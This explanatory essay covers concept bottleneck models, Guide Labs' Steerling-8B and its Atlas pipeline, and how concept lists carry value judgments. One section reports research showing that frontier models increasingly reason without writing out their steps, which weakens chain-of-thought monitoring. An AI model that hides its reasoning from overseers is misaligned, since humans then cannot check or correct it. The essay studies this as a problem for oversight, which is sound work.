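# Who Chooses the Ontology When AI Models Are Built to Think in Human Concepts

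## How does a model think in human concepts?

An AI language model turns text into numbers, transforms them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and turns the result back into text. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the rules by adjusting billions of internal values, called parameters, until the model's outputs fit the training data. The model can work well even if nobody knows what a given internal number stands for. Some researchers try to work that out after training. Others make the model *legible by design*, building it so that its calculations must pass through named concepts that a person can read.

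A *concept*, in this field, is a named category that a person can recognise and a model can learn to detect, such as "risk" or "bone spur". The *concept vocabulary* is the full list of concepts that a developer trains a model to use, with their definitions. A *taxonomy* arranges that list into broader and narrower categories, so that "bone spur" sits under "joint damage". In philosophy, *ontology* is the study of what exists, but in computing an ontology is an explicit account of the kinds of things a system recognises and how they relate. An ontology of the knee, for example, might record that a bone spur grows at the edge of a joint and is a sign of arthritis. A database can run for years on categories that a philosopher would say do not exist.

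### The concept bottleneck

Researchers were building image classifiers around named attributes by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon beat them on accuracy and the idea faded. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, brought it back. Their main example is a network that grades the severity of arthritis from a knee x-ray. An ordinary network goes straight from pixels to grade. Theirs has two parts. The first, g, takes the image x and produces ten scores, one each for concepts such as joint space narrowing, bone spurs and calcification. The second, f, takes those ten scores and computes the grade:

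ŷ = f(g(x))

Here ŷ is the predicted grade. Because f never receives the image, the image can affect the grade only through the ten scores, which is why the design is called a *concept bottleneck model*.

Training such a model means reducing two losses, which are numbers that measure how wrong the model is. The task loss compares the predicted grade with the radiologists' grade. The concept loss compares each concept score with the radiologists' label for that concept, so someone has to label the training images for every concept on the list. Koh and colleagues tried training the two parts separately, one after the other, and jointly on a weighted sum of the losses. In joint training, as the weight on the concept loss shrinks towards zero, the model turns back into an ordinary network, and a score can carry information that its name does not describe (*concept leakage*).

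The jointly trained model was about as accurate as the ordinary network. Its error on the x-rays was slightly lower, 0.418 compared with 0.441. On a harder test, telling 200 bird species apart using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, it misidentified 19.9 percent of the photographs, compared with 17.5 percent for the ordinary network.

The bottleneck lets a person correct a concept by hand. Suppose a radiologist sees that the "bone spur" in an image is only an artefact. She overwrites that one score, and f recalculates the grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy rose well above that of the ordinary network. The correction changes a number inside the model, but it doesn't show what would happen to a real knee if a surgeon removed a spur. It also depends on how well the score matches the concept, so if the model detects bone spurs badly, editing the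 "bone spur" score may not change the grade in a sensible way.

Human decisions shaped the bird data before training began. The attribute labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues settled them by majority for each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labeled as having them. This is a reasonable way to clean up data, but it meant that a crow whose wings looked brown in its photograph went into training as a black-winged bird.

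### Steerling-8B, step by step

Ten concepts may be enough for grading a knee, but no list covers everything people write about, and a language model limited to a list would lose whatever the list omits. Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs, therefore adds two channels to its named concepts. According to the release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model has about 33,000 *known* concepts, which had names before training, and about 100,000 *discovered* concepts, which it learned without labels and which people can name only afterwards, if at all. A *residual channel* carries everything else.

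*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Guide Labs Team, 2026) gives the fullest account of the mechanism. It defines a concept as a pair made up of a "model variable", the quantity used in the calculation, and a "semantic card", which shows a person a short label, a one-sentence description and a set of characteristic words. For known concepts, the cards exist before the model does.

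A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in the text, the main body of the network produces a *hidden state*, h, a long list of numbers that summarises the token and its context. In an ordinary model h goes directly to a final layer, which turns it into a score for every token that could stand at that position. The higher the score, the likelier the token. (Steerling-8B fills in blanked-out positions a block at a time, where most chatbots write strictly from left to right, but Guide Labs has fitted the same concept machinery to both sorts of model.)

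Steerling-8B takes h apart before the final layer sees it. A small network gives each known concept a score between 0 and 1 for that position. Each known concept also has an *embedding*, a learned list of numbers as long as h. Multiplying every embedding by its concept's score and adding up the results gives the known part, k̂. A second small network does the same for the discovered concepts and gives the discovered part, û. The residual, ε, is what is left over:

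ε = h − k̂ − û

The model then puts the three parts back together and passes the sum to the final layer. The score of any candidate token y is therefore

ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

where

- ℓ_y is the output score (the "logit") of token y;
- W_y is the list of numbers that the final layer holds for token y, as long as h;
- the dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products;
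- k̂, û and ε are the known part, the discovered part and the residual.

In a toy example with invented numbers, the hidden state is h = (3, 1). A known concept, "risk", scores 0.9 and has the embedding (2, 0), so k̂ = (1.8, 0). One discovered concept scores 0.5 and has the embedding (0, 1), so û = (0, 0.5). This leaves a residual of ε = (1.2, 0.5). If the token "diversify" has W_y = (1, 2), the dot products of k̂, û and ε with W_y are 1.8, 1.0 and 2.2. They add up to 5, which equals h·W_y. The two concepts account for 2.8 of the 5 points, or 56 percent, and the residual accounts for the rest.

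k̂ and û are both sums over concepts, so their terms split further into one contribution per concept. The finished model has at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts active at once, so a reader who wants to know why a token scored highly has up to 160 concept contributions to look at, plus the residual.

The sum is exact because Guide Labs defines the residual as whatever the concepts fail to cover. Random embeddings would satisfy the equation just as well. The team acknowledges this, warning that a dominant residual would leave the breakdown "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". Training therefore has to make the terms meaningful, and it uses four losses. The first is the usual loss for predicting text. The second is a concept loss, as in the x-ray model, which rewards scores that agree with labels on the training text. Each label marks only that a concept occurs somewhere in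 a short passage, so a high score at any one token satisfies it. The third loss trains the discovered concepts to fill in what the known ones miss, and the fourth penalises overlap between the two. Training also drops part of the residual at random to discourage the model from relying on it.

Known and discovered concepts together account for 87.6 percent of the size of the output scores, by the measure in the toy example, averaged over text held back from training. That share is high, but it combines named and unnamed concepts, so we can't tell from it how much of the output depends on words that a person chose. Guide Labs could have forced the figure to 100 percent by removing the residual, but kept the residual because smaller models lost too much capability without it in trial runs.

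### One answer about savings

The worked example in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* is a question about whether to put all of one's savings into one stock. Steerling-8B Instruct, the version for answering users, replies that the choice is not easy and offers two headings, risk and diversification. Guide Labs lists the five concepts that contributed most to one passage of the answer. Each concept's total is the sum of its contributions to the scores of the tokens the model produced in that passage.

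| Contribution | Concept |
|---|---|
| 0.017 | Risk and Danger |
| 0.011 | Investing and Capital Markets |
| 0.0094 | Retail Speculative Trading |
| 0.0085 | Small Number Representations |
| 0.0064 | Second-Person Address |

The figures are most useful as ratios. Risk and Danger contributed about one and a half times as much as Investing and Capital Markets, but a figure of 0.017 does not mean that the passage is 1.7 percent about risk. The top three concepts relate to the passage's subject, while the other two relate to its form and presumably reflect the numbered list and the word "you".

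A developer who found the answer too alarming could turn down Risk and Danger and generate the answer again. This is called *steering*, and it is the language-model counterpart of overwriting the bone-spur score. How well steering works is a separate empirical question.

The answer in the example also misuses a term when it warns that someone with all their money in one stock faces "systemic risk". In finance, that term means a threat to the whole financial system. The danger of holding a single stock is close to the opposite, a risk specific to one company that diversification removes. The five contributions in the table show that the passage drew on the idea of risk, but not that it drew on the wrong kind.

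### Naming before training and naming after

Researchers usually look for concepts in a model after it has been trained. One tool is the probe, a simple classifier used to look for a concept in the hidden state. Another is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Someone then examines the text that activates a feature and names the feature.

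Guide Labs' main complaint about probes is that they detect information in the model whether or not the model uses it. The team also cites evidence that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points learn different features. Guide Labs sells an alternative, so its criticisms should be read with some caution, but Koh and colleagues had found some supporting evidence six years earlier. When they probed an ordinary network for bird attributes, they got 9.3 percent of the attributes wrong, against about 3 percent for the bottleneck models. The ordinary network was apparently not organised around the attributes that birders use.

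For the question of who chooses the concepts, whether they are named before or after training matters more than the error rates. A probe or an autoencoder is applied to a model that already exists, so a badly chosen name misdescribes something that would have been there anyway. A legible-by-design model is trained to fit concepts named in advance, so a badly chosen concept becomes part of how the model works. Steerling-8B combines the two approaches. Its 100,000 discovered concepts are much like an autoencoder's features, in that someone still has to examine and name them.

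### Why builders want legibility, and how far this has got

Until recently, the most convenient way to see how a capable model thinks was to read its *chain of thought*, the working that it writes out before answering. This is becoming less useful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, the most capable ones, before release. Its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents evidence that several of the properties that make these models monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated". In one AISI test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) on the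 Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models that predict text better also reason better without writing down their steps, and they expect the problem to grow as models improve. If models write down less of their reasoning, overseers need something else to read, and a calculation that runs through named concepts is an obvious candidate.

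It would be a partial replacement at best, because Steerling-8B's concepts sit at the end of the network, between the last hidden state and the output. The earlier layers, where any silent reasoning would happen, are as opaque as in other models, and Guide Labs does not claim otherwise. For one of those 40-minute problems, the breakdown might show that the answer drew on, say, a concept for number theory, but it would not show the proof.

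No one has shown that the design works in a frontier model either. Steerling-8B, with 8 billion parameters and 1.35 trillion training tokens, is small by the standards of late 2026 and nowhere near the frontier. It averages 51.6 percent across seven standard benchmarks, ahead of the older LLaMA2 7B at 48.2 but well behind OLMo 2 7B at 67.3, though both used more computing power in training. Guide Labs calculates that the concept machinery, 4 percent of the parameters at this size, would shrink to under 1 percent in a frontier model. The added overhead may therefore be small, but it is unknown whether a list of 33,000 concepts would still account for much of the output of a far more capable model.

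At any size, though, the semantic cards have to be ready before training begins. When Steerling-8B answered the question about savings, its list of concepts already combined Risk and Danger into one, and already had a heading containing the word "speculative" that might cover a small investor buying shares.

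## Who chooses the concepts today?

Builders of legible-by-design models use a list of concepts written by experts, ask a language model for one, or extract one from a body of text or from the inside of another model. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) catalogued more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models and recorded where each got its concepts. In its table, none of the ten papers from 2020 to 2022 relied on a language model or an image-and-text model to choose concepts, but about three in five of the 2025 papers did.

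### Experts write the list

An expert list is useful because the people who will read the explanations already use its terms. The ten knee concepts in the x-ray model came with radiologists' labels. But labelling is expensive, so expert lists tend to be short, and many researchers use the labels that came with a public dataset. Knab and colleagues classify such labels as "ground truth", although they reflect only what somebody decided to record.

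Researchers still use the 112 bird attributes that Koh and colleagues used in 2020. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) uses six concepts to help people tell a Le Conte's sparrow from a Savannah sparrow. To choose them, the researchers took the attributes on which the two species' labels differed and dropped those "open to more subjective interpretation", such as the main colour of the bird's body. They kept "yellow nape" and "brown crown". Perhaps people agree more readily about the colour of a small patch than about that of a whole bird, but the researchers decided which attributes were too subjective, and their decision determined which reasons the model could give.

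### A language model writes the list

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) uses GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, instead of an expert to generate concepts for each class the classifier has to recognise. Filters then remove any concept that is longer than 30 characters, or too close in meaning to a class name or to another concept already on the list. Closeness is measured by *cosine similarity*, a score computed from two embeddings that is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. The cut-offs are 0.85 for class names and 0.9 for other concepts. A last filter removes concepts that CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, doesn't find in the training images.

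Later papers used the same method. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) includes two of its GPT-4 prompts, one for "the most important features for recognizing something as a {class}" and one for "the things most commonly seen around a {class}". Because of the second prompt, the model may recognise a thing by its usual surroundings. Where a dataset has only one level of classes, GPT-4 also sorts them into broader categories, so it supplies the taxonomy as well as the vocabulary.

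The filters determine much of the final concept list. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) ran the procedure five times on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small pictures in 100 classes. The language model proposed about 26 concepts per class on average, and about 17 remained after filtering. The length rule applies regardless of meaning, so it removes a 31-character concept even if a reader might have found it useful.

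Some researchers use the method in medicine too. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) used GPT-4o to propose the concepts for a set of chest x-rays showing collapsed lungs, and a second model to mark which images contained them. Radiologists had done both jobs for the knee. For *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023), people started the list by labelling film reviews for acting, storyline, emotional arousal and cinematography, and ChatGPT extended it from those examples. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that models were two to three percentage points more accurate with general, ready-made concept sets than with machine-written ones.

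### Atlas extracts the list from text

Extraction looks for groupings in existing material, which can be another model. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) takes features from inside a trained model, names them, and collects about 1,000 labelled images for each. *AnyBottle* (2026) adds such features one at a time from a pool, choosing whichever best accounts for the cases where the small model still disagrees with an opaque "teacher" model. This keeps the list short, but a concept that people care about is unlikely to be included if it makes no difference to the teacher's answers.

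Guide Labs wanted concepts that people would recognise and doubted that features from a model's interior would qualify, so it extracted its list from text with a pipeline called Atlas. Monson, Azim and Adebayo (2025) first described the pipeline in *Atlas*, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives a later account that differs in some details. Together, the two papers show who or what made the decision at each step.

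| Step | Result | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choose documents | 6.6 million documents | Guide Labs, which balanced them across types of source |
| Cut them into passages | 44 million chunks | Length limits set by Guide Labs |
| Tag each chunk | About 500 million tags, 14 million of them unique | Mistral-Small, filling in fields that Guide Labs designed |
| Group similar tags | 80,000 clusters | An embedding model and a clustering algorithm; Guide Labs picked the number |
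| Drop incoherent clusters | 17,443 dropped, 62,557 kept | Mistral-Small's scores and Guide Labs' cut-offs |
| Name each cluster | A short label and a one-sentence description | Mistral-Small |
| Merge near-duplicates | About 33,606 concepts | Similarity thresholds set by Guide Labs; a language model wrote the merged names |
| Add separate lists | 33,732 labels | Guide Labs |

Guide Labs had Mistral-Small tag each text by filling in a form with four to six fields, and the form differed by kind of text. For a web page, the fields were the topic, the purpose, the tone and any secondary matter. For mathematics, they included the proof technique, the notation and the difficulty. Scientific writing usually had no field for tone. An aspect of a text that no field covers is less likely to become a tag, and an idea that never becomes a tag can't become a concept. Guide Labs accepted many overlapping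 tags because later steps could remove synonyms, "while absent concepts cannot be recovered downstream".

Guide Labs chose Mistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, because it was the smallest model tested that reliably produced output in the required format. Microsoft's Phi models fell into repetitive loops, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B often returned the wrong number of fields. The choice was a sensible engineering decision, because an error rate of 1 percent would have spoiled about 440,000 of the 44 million chunks to be tagged. But it means the whole list is built from one model's way of describing text, and Guide Labs picked that model largely for its formatting.

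Guide Labs had to choose the number of concepts, because nothing in the data fixed it. It tried grouping the tags into anything from 100 to 100,000 clusters and settled on 80,000, because adding more made the clusters only slightly more coherent but took more computation. To measure coherence, it had Mistral-Small score sets of ten tags from each cluster on a scale of 1 to 10. It kept a cluster if the tags at its centre scored at least 9, a random selection at least 8, and the tags at its edge at least 7. Its example of a cluster that failed contains "karrablast", "karol", "kadare" and "kalendar", which have little in common but their spelling. Dropping that cluster seems right, but an embedding model is probably more likely to group unfamiliar words by spelling, so the filter may disproportionately remove concepts from subjects and languages that the model covers badly.

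Mistral-Small wrote a label for each survivor from 50 to 100 tags, with common tags more likely to be included. An example from Monson and colleagues shows how far a label can drift from the text. In a passage about the Mesopotamian goddess Inanna, a farmer and a god compete to marry her. One of the tags Mistral-Small gave the passage was "goddess-suitors", which the pipeline assigned to the concept "Divine Feminine Figures", even though the suitors are male.

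Merging then removed almost half of the named clusters. Guide Labs linked labels whose descriptions had a cosine similarity above 0.95, found groups of closely linked labels, and had a language model write one new label for each group. It repeated this at 0.90 and then 0.85, allowing less similar labels to be merged each time. It says it chose these thresholds "based on empirical evidence". A heading such as Risk and Danger may well have come from such a merge. The thresholds thus determined which ideas were treated as the same, a question people can debate at length.

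To apply the list to the training data, Guide Labs trained a smaller model, the annotator, on 2.3 million chunks and used it to label the full corpus of about 11 billion chunks. Steerling-8B learned its known concepts from those labels, so in practice the labels determine what each concept covers, which may not match the description on its semantic card.

Guide Labs checked the results mostly with Mistral-Small, the same model that had written the tags, scored the clusters and named the concepts. It rated 98.0 percent of concept assignments a success, which meant a score of at least 2 out of 5, defined in the rating instructions as "weakly present/tangentially related". The average score was 3.50. The annotator's own assignments averaged 2.94 on text it hadn't seen in training. People who rated a sample of 50 chunks gave slightly higher scores than Mistral-Small, so there is no sign that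 the model overrated its own work. But the scores suggest that many labels in the training data only loosely fit the passages they mark.

### The labels that Guide Labs wrote itself

Guide Labs defined a small part of the list itself rather than deriving it by clustering the text. The 33,732 labels include roughly 80 for tone, 38 for demographic references and 8 that Guide Labs calls alignment-relevant, meaning that they bear on whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* states that "we define finite candidate lists" for these three areas. A language model then picked the entries that applied to each chunk.

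These 126 labels make up less than 0.4 percent of the total, but they cover some of the most contestable topics on the list. Demographic labels are more likely to offend people than a cluster about orbital mechanics, because somebody has to decide which groups of people get a name and where one group stops and the next begins. In an illustration of the training data, the sentence "Alice likes ice cream" carries the labels Female and Dessert. The pipeline could have extracted "dessert" from millions of tags about food, but "Female" presumably comes from the list of 38.

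There are good reasons to write such lists by hand. A developer who wants to monitor a model for particular kinds of harm can't rely on a clustering algorithm to find them, and a fixed list of tones is easier to use than thousands of overlapping ones. A handwritten list is also easier to question than a similarity threshold, because the person who chose its contents could be asked to defend them. Still, people inside a company made an ordinary editorial decision about what a model should be able to detect in people and in its own behaviour.

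### Does the list mirror the corpus?

Guide Labs arranged the finished list using the Library of Congress Classification, which the national library of the United States uses to organise its books. A machine-readable outline of the classification has 6,517 headings, and the concepts fell under about 2,600 of them. Of the concepts, 38 percent were in science, 15 percent each in technology and the social sciences, and 8 percent in medicine. Mathematical analysis, geometry and algebra together have over 3,700 concepts. Because the list was already finished, the classification didn't determine which concepts are on it, but it does affect how anyone looking for gaps will see the list.

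*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* says this spread reflects the training corpus "rather than an editorial choice about which domains matter". That is true in the sense that nobody at Guide Labs set a quota of 38 percent for science, but it isn't a very accurate description of how the list relates to the corpus.

The first problem is that the sample's mix of text differs from the training data's. Guide Labs balanced the 6.6 million documents across five categories: web text, general academic knowledge, mathematics, code, and questions with answers. (Monson and colleagues count six, with about a million documents in each.) Web text was at most about a fifth of the sample. In the corpus used for the main stage of training, web text and machine-written rephrasings of it make up 93 percent of the documents and 84 percent of the tokens. The two dedicated mathematics collections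 supply 0.3 percent of the documents. A later stage of training added mathematics and code, but its 150 billion tokens were only about a ninth of the training total. The sample and the main corpus also drew their web text from different collections of web pages.

The way Atlas counts tags also favours subjects with many technical terms. Each unique tag went into the clustering once, however often it occurred, so the number of concepts a subject gains depends much more on how many different terms it has than on how much text there is about it. Mathematics and the sciences have many distinct technical terms, and the forms for mathematical text had fields for several kinds of them. The most frequent tags in the sample include "academic writing", "research reporting", "biology" and "physics", roughly as expected from a sample weighted towards scholarship.

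None of this makes the sample a bad one, since a proportional sample would have been overwhelmingly web text and might have produced a list with very few mathematical concepts. Elsewhere in the paper, Guide Labs describes the mixture as a "substrate for concept extraction", chosen for its variety of styles and subjects, which seems the better description. But aiming for variety was Guide Labs' choice, and finding out how much the balancing changed the list would require running Atlas again on a proportional sample.

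### What the human study tested

Because a language model, Mistral-Small, named the concepts, Guide Labs worried that it might have given fluent labels to clusters that no person would recognise as ideas. The company tested this in a two-phase study.

For each of 100 concepts, spread across the branches of the library scheme, it drew up a list of words that are unusually common in passages carrying that concept. The measure was

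lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

where P(w | c) is the frequency of word w in passages labelled with concept c, and P(w) is its frequency in all passages. If "orbit" makes up 1 word in 100 in passages about planetary motion and 1 in 10,000 overall, its lift is 100. Nine annotators saw only these words. They wrote a name for each list and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the words formed a single concept. In 55 percent of the 303 responses, the annotator found a recognisable concept, giving it a 4 or 5. Another 27 percent were borderline, and in 17 percent the words looked incoherent or noisy.

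In the second phase, eight annotators rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts. They didn't know where any name came from, and nobody rated a name they had written. The Atlas labels averaged 3.98, and the names written by other annotators averaged 3.50. Labels borrowed from similar concepts did worse, averaging 2.72 when the concepts had similar embeddings and 2.08 when they were close together in the library scheme.

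This is a decent result for Atlas. The raters plainly weren't approving everything, and the Atlas labels did best where the words were clearest, as one would expect if Mistral-Small was naming something real. The comparison with human names was slightly uneven. Mistral-Small had worked from tags, while the annotators had only a list of words, sometimes from technical fields they may not have known. But the raters judged every name against that same list, which should have helped the annotators.

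The study tests whether names are recognisable. An annotator could give "Divine Feminine Figures" a 5 for a list of words about goddesses without being asked whether the concept should also include their suitors. No one asked the annotators which ideas were missing, whether two merged concepts should have stayed separate, or whether a name was fair to the people it describes. Completeness is especially hard to test this way because every question started from a concept already on the list. Guide Labs acknowledges part of this, writing that the study validates the labelling method rather than each concept, and that particular fields may need their own audits.

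### A list that outsiders can inspect

Auditing a model's concepts requires access to them. Guide Labs has published an interactive map of about a tenth of Steerling-8B's concepts, and in March 2026 it released a complete list for a different corpus. *The FineWeb Concept Atlas* (Monson, 2026) describes that corpus, a collection of educational web pages totalling 10.18 billion tokens, which Guide Labs labelled with an improved version of the pipeline. FineWeb Atlas has 16,790 concepts, about half as many as Steerling-8B's list. Anyone can download the concepts' names, descriptions, labelled passages and places in the library scheme. The documentation, *FineWeb Atlas (v0)*, warns that the labels are machine-generated and noisy, especially for rare concepts.

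The release shows that the number of labels in a group can be a poor guide to how often they appear. The average passage carries 14.73 labels, and 6.90 of them describe tone. If Steerling-8B's training data is similar, the 80 or so tones that Guide Labs wrote by hand appear far more often than their share of the list would suggest. Some labels are also so broad that they distinguish very little. For example, "matter-of-fact" applies to 83.58 percent of passages.

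People who use Steerling-8B see the list of concepts through Clarity, a chat service that Guide Labs opened to invited users in June 2026. They can search the concept names and turn a concept up or down. In one demonstration, the model described a computer scientist as a man, and Guide Labs tried to correct this by turning down the concept "Person-Role Nouns".

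## How does a list of concepts carry value judgments?

People who make a concept list decide which concepts go on it, what to call them, how finely to divide each subject, where each concept sits in the hierarchy and where its boundary falls. Any of these decisions can involve a value judgment. Abortion is a useful example because people disagree about it so strongly that even small choices are noticeable. FineWeb Atlas, the concept list that Guide Labs released for anyone to download, has four topics whose names begin with "abortion".

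| Concept | Description, in brief | Class | Passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Deliberately ending a pregnancy; often contentious in politics, ethics and medicine | J (political science) | 87,411 |
| Abortion debate | The dispute over ending pregnancies, with its legal, ethical and social aspects | J (political science) | 16,884 |
| Abortion debate | The two opposing sides, one for a right to choose, the other for protecting the fetus | B (philosophy, psychology, religion) | 23,765 |
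| Abortion legislation | The law and politics of permitting or restricting abortion | K (law) | 15,128 |

The class letters come from the Library of Congress Classification. An automated pipeline produced the names, descriptions and classes, so the entries show what users of the list get but aren't evidence of what anyone at Guide Labs thinks about abortion.

### Which concepts, and under what names

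The general entry on abortion covers the whole subject, and the three narrower ones all concern the public dispute. No entry beginning with "abortion" is about surgical methods, safety or aftercare, though broader medical concepts may cover them. A developer who trained a model on these labels could increase or reduce its discussion of abortion law separately, but would have no equally direct way to do the same for aftercare. The web pages behind the list probably contain more argument about abortion than explanation of it, but a list that reflects this imbalance still makes the public dispute easier to monitor than the medical information.

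"Abortion" is a fairly neutral word, but it is harder for a list of concepts to name the two sides of the debate neutrally. The thesaurus of ICPSR, a social-science data archive at the University of Michigan, has an entry for *pro-choice movement* and lists "abortion rights movement" as a non-preferred term for it. According to the Religion Stylebook's entry *abortion*, the Associated Press gives reporters the opposite advice, which is to write "abortion rights" instead of "pro-choice" and "anti-abortion" instead of "pro-life". Both rules are attempts at fairness. ICPSR calls each movement by the name its members prefer, while the Associated Press describes what each side supports or opposes. The United Nations uses the heading *Reproductive Freedom* in place of both "pro-choice movement" and "pro-abortion movement", though many people who accept the first name would reject the second.

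The description of the second "Abortion debate" is also an attempt to be fair, since it gives each side a cause. But its wording isn't quite even. One side uses the phrase "right to choose" about itself, while many people on the other side would say "unborn child" instead of "fetus". The description also assumes there are two sides. The Religion Stylebook reminds journalists that many people support or oppose abortion only in some circumstances, and those people don't fit either half.

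### How finely, and where in the hierarchy

FineWeb Atlas has 57 topics whose names begin with "Academia" or "Academic", including separate concepts for "Academic awards" and "Academic recognition". But a single concept, "Abuse in relationships", covers both the mistreatment of dependents by their caregivers and violence between intimate partners. Anyone who wanted to count or steer only one of these would need a different concept. This is probably because web pages use many different terms for academic life, but users of the list still get finer distinctions for academic honours than for abuse.

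The two concepts named "Abortion debate" are probably an accident of the same kind. Among the first hundred entries in alphabetical order, five names occur twice, including "Academic writing" and "Access control", so the topic of abortion doesn't seem to have caused the duplication. But a developer who turned down one "Abortion debate" would leave the other active, and might not notice. If Guide Labs merged the two, it would have to choose either political science or philosophy as the primary class, because each concept has at most one.

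That limit makes the choice of class matter more than it would in a system that allowed several. The Library of Congress's outline of the social sciences has a range called "Family size", in a subclass on the family, marriage and women, which includes the numbers that medical librarians use for the social and religious aspects of abortion. The Library of Congress therefore doesn't treat abortion as mainly a political subject. The National Library of Medicine's *Obstetrics. Pregnancy* (2026) puts induced abortion under obstetrics, near caesarean section and the induction of labour. It has separate places for legal abortion, illegal abortion and public health, with cross-references between them. An older version of this schedule used the term "criminal abortion", which the librarians later changed to "illegal abortion" without changing the number.

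Each place a list can file abortion suggests a different starting point. Under medicine, it is a procedure with risks and indications, which an opponent might say assumes that it is healthcare. Under philosophy and religion it is first a moral question, and under law it is a matter of what the state permits. Filing it under "family size" puts it close to family planning. Under political science, it is a public dispute to settle, which might seem strange to a doctor or a patient. These filings aren't neutral, even though none is false. The same problem arises with reproductive rights. The Library of Congress's heading *Reproductive rights* records that the medical thesaurus MeSH puts the subject under human rights, while UNESCO's thesaurus puts it under women's rights.

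The class assigned to a concept can also lead developers to exclude text about that concept without having decided to. Suppose a developer wanted to make a model less political and removed every passage with a label from class J. This would remove at least 87,411 passages about abortion, including any that only explained the procedure. A developer who collected medical text by selecting concepts in class R, medicine, would miss the same passages unless they also had a medical label.

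### Where the boundary falls

Doctors sometimes call a miscarriage a "spontaneous abortion". FineWeb Atlas defines abortion as deliberate, so a passage about a miscarriage falls outside the concept. But a classifier can't be certain which kind a passage is about, so it gives a probability. Somebody has to decide how high that probability must be for the concept to apply, or "fire".

There are two possible mistakes. A *false positive* applies the concept where it doesn't belong, at a cost C_FP, and a *false negative* misses a real case, at a cost C_FN. If p is the probability that the concept belongs, firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Firing is the cheaper choice when

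p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is four times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and if the reverse is true, it is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. The formula assumes the probabilities are accurate and correct decisions do no harm.

Suppose the classifier gives a message about a miscarriage a 0.4 probability of fitting the concept. One company uses the concept to show people up-to-date legal information about abortion. It thinks a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, because someone might break the law without knowing it. If the less serious error counts as 1, firing has an expected harm of 0.6 and not firing has an expected harm of 1.6, so the concept fires. Another company uses the concept to flag accounts for investigators, and it thinks wrongly exposing a woman to suspicion is four times as bad as missing a case. Firing then has an expected harm of 2.4 and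 not firing 0.4, so the concept does not fire. The message, classifier and definition are the same in both cases. The results differ only because the companies weigh the harms differently, which involves comparing harms to different people.

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that no evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should want more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call this reasoning the *argument from inductive risk*.

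One objection is that scientists could report the probability and leave the decision to somebody else. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that this is the probability. That does not seem to follow, since a forecaster can give a 30 percent chance of rain without holding a further belief that needs its own threshold, and philosophers still disagree about whether anyone has answered the objection. For concept models, the objection suggests that developers could usefully publish the scores and let each user set a threshold for a particular purpose. This only partly solves the problem, because the classifier learned to give those scores from passages that somebody had already decided how to label.

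Douglas gives a better reply to the objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), which looks at decisions made long before anyone accepts a theory. Her main case is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and examined their livers for tumours. Pathologists classified the slides from the female rats in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and got a different tumour count each time. The paper industry paid for the 1990 review, in which seven pathologists couldn't agree on many of the slides and settled them by majority vote, much as the builders of the bird model settled the colour of a crow's wings.

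Calling every borderline growth harmless would make dioxin look safer than it may be, and calling every one malignant would make it look more dangerous. The first error harms the public, while the second mostly harms industry. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 review. Hiding the rats' doses from the pathologists would normally reduce bias, but the higher doses had visibly damaged the liver, and the slides showing that damage included most of the borderline cases. A regulator who received only the final counts couldn't undo the pathologists' decisions by choosing a different threshold later, and someone who receives a finished set of concept labels can't undo the decisions behind them that way either.

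Guide Labs made a similar decision when it set the pass mark for its labels at 2 out of 5, which Monson and colleagues call "intentionally permissive" because minor tags capture detail. They didn't calculate the pass mark from the consequences of errors, but it accepts weak matches to avoid missing things. That is sensible for an index of topics, but less so for a concept that could get someone into trouble. Monson and colleagues applied the same standard to all of FineWeb Atlas, from "Acceleration" to "Abuse in relationships".

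### Values inside the definition

Thresholds matter even for a concept with a purely factual definition, but other concepts have an evaluation in their meaning. The philosopher Bernard Williams called these *thick concepts* in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains, he thought they were both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding". To call someone selfish is usually to criticise them, but the word only fits if they put their own interests ahead of other people's. "Bad" and "wrong" are thin by comparison, since they evaluate an act and convey little else about it.

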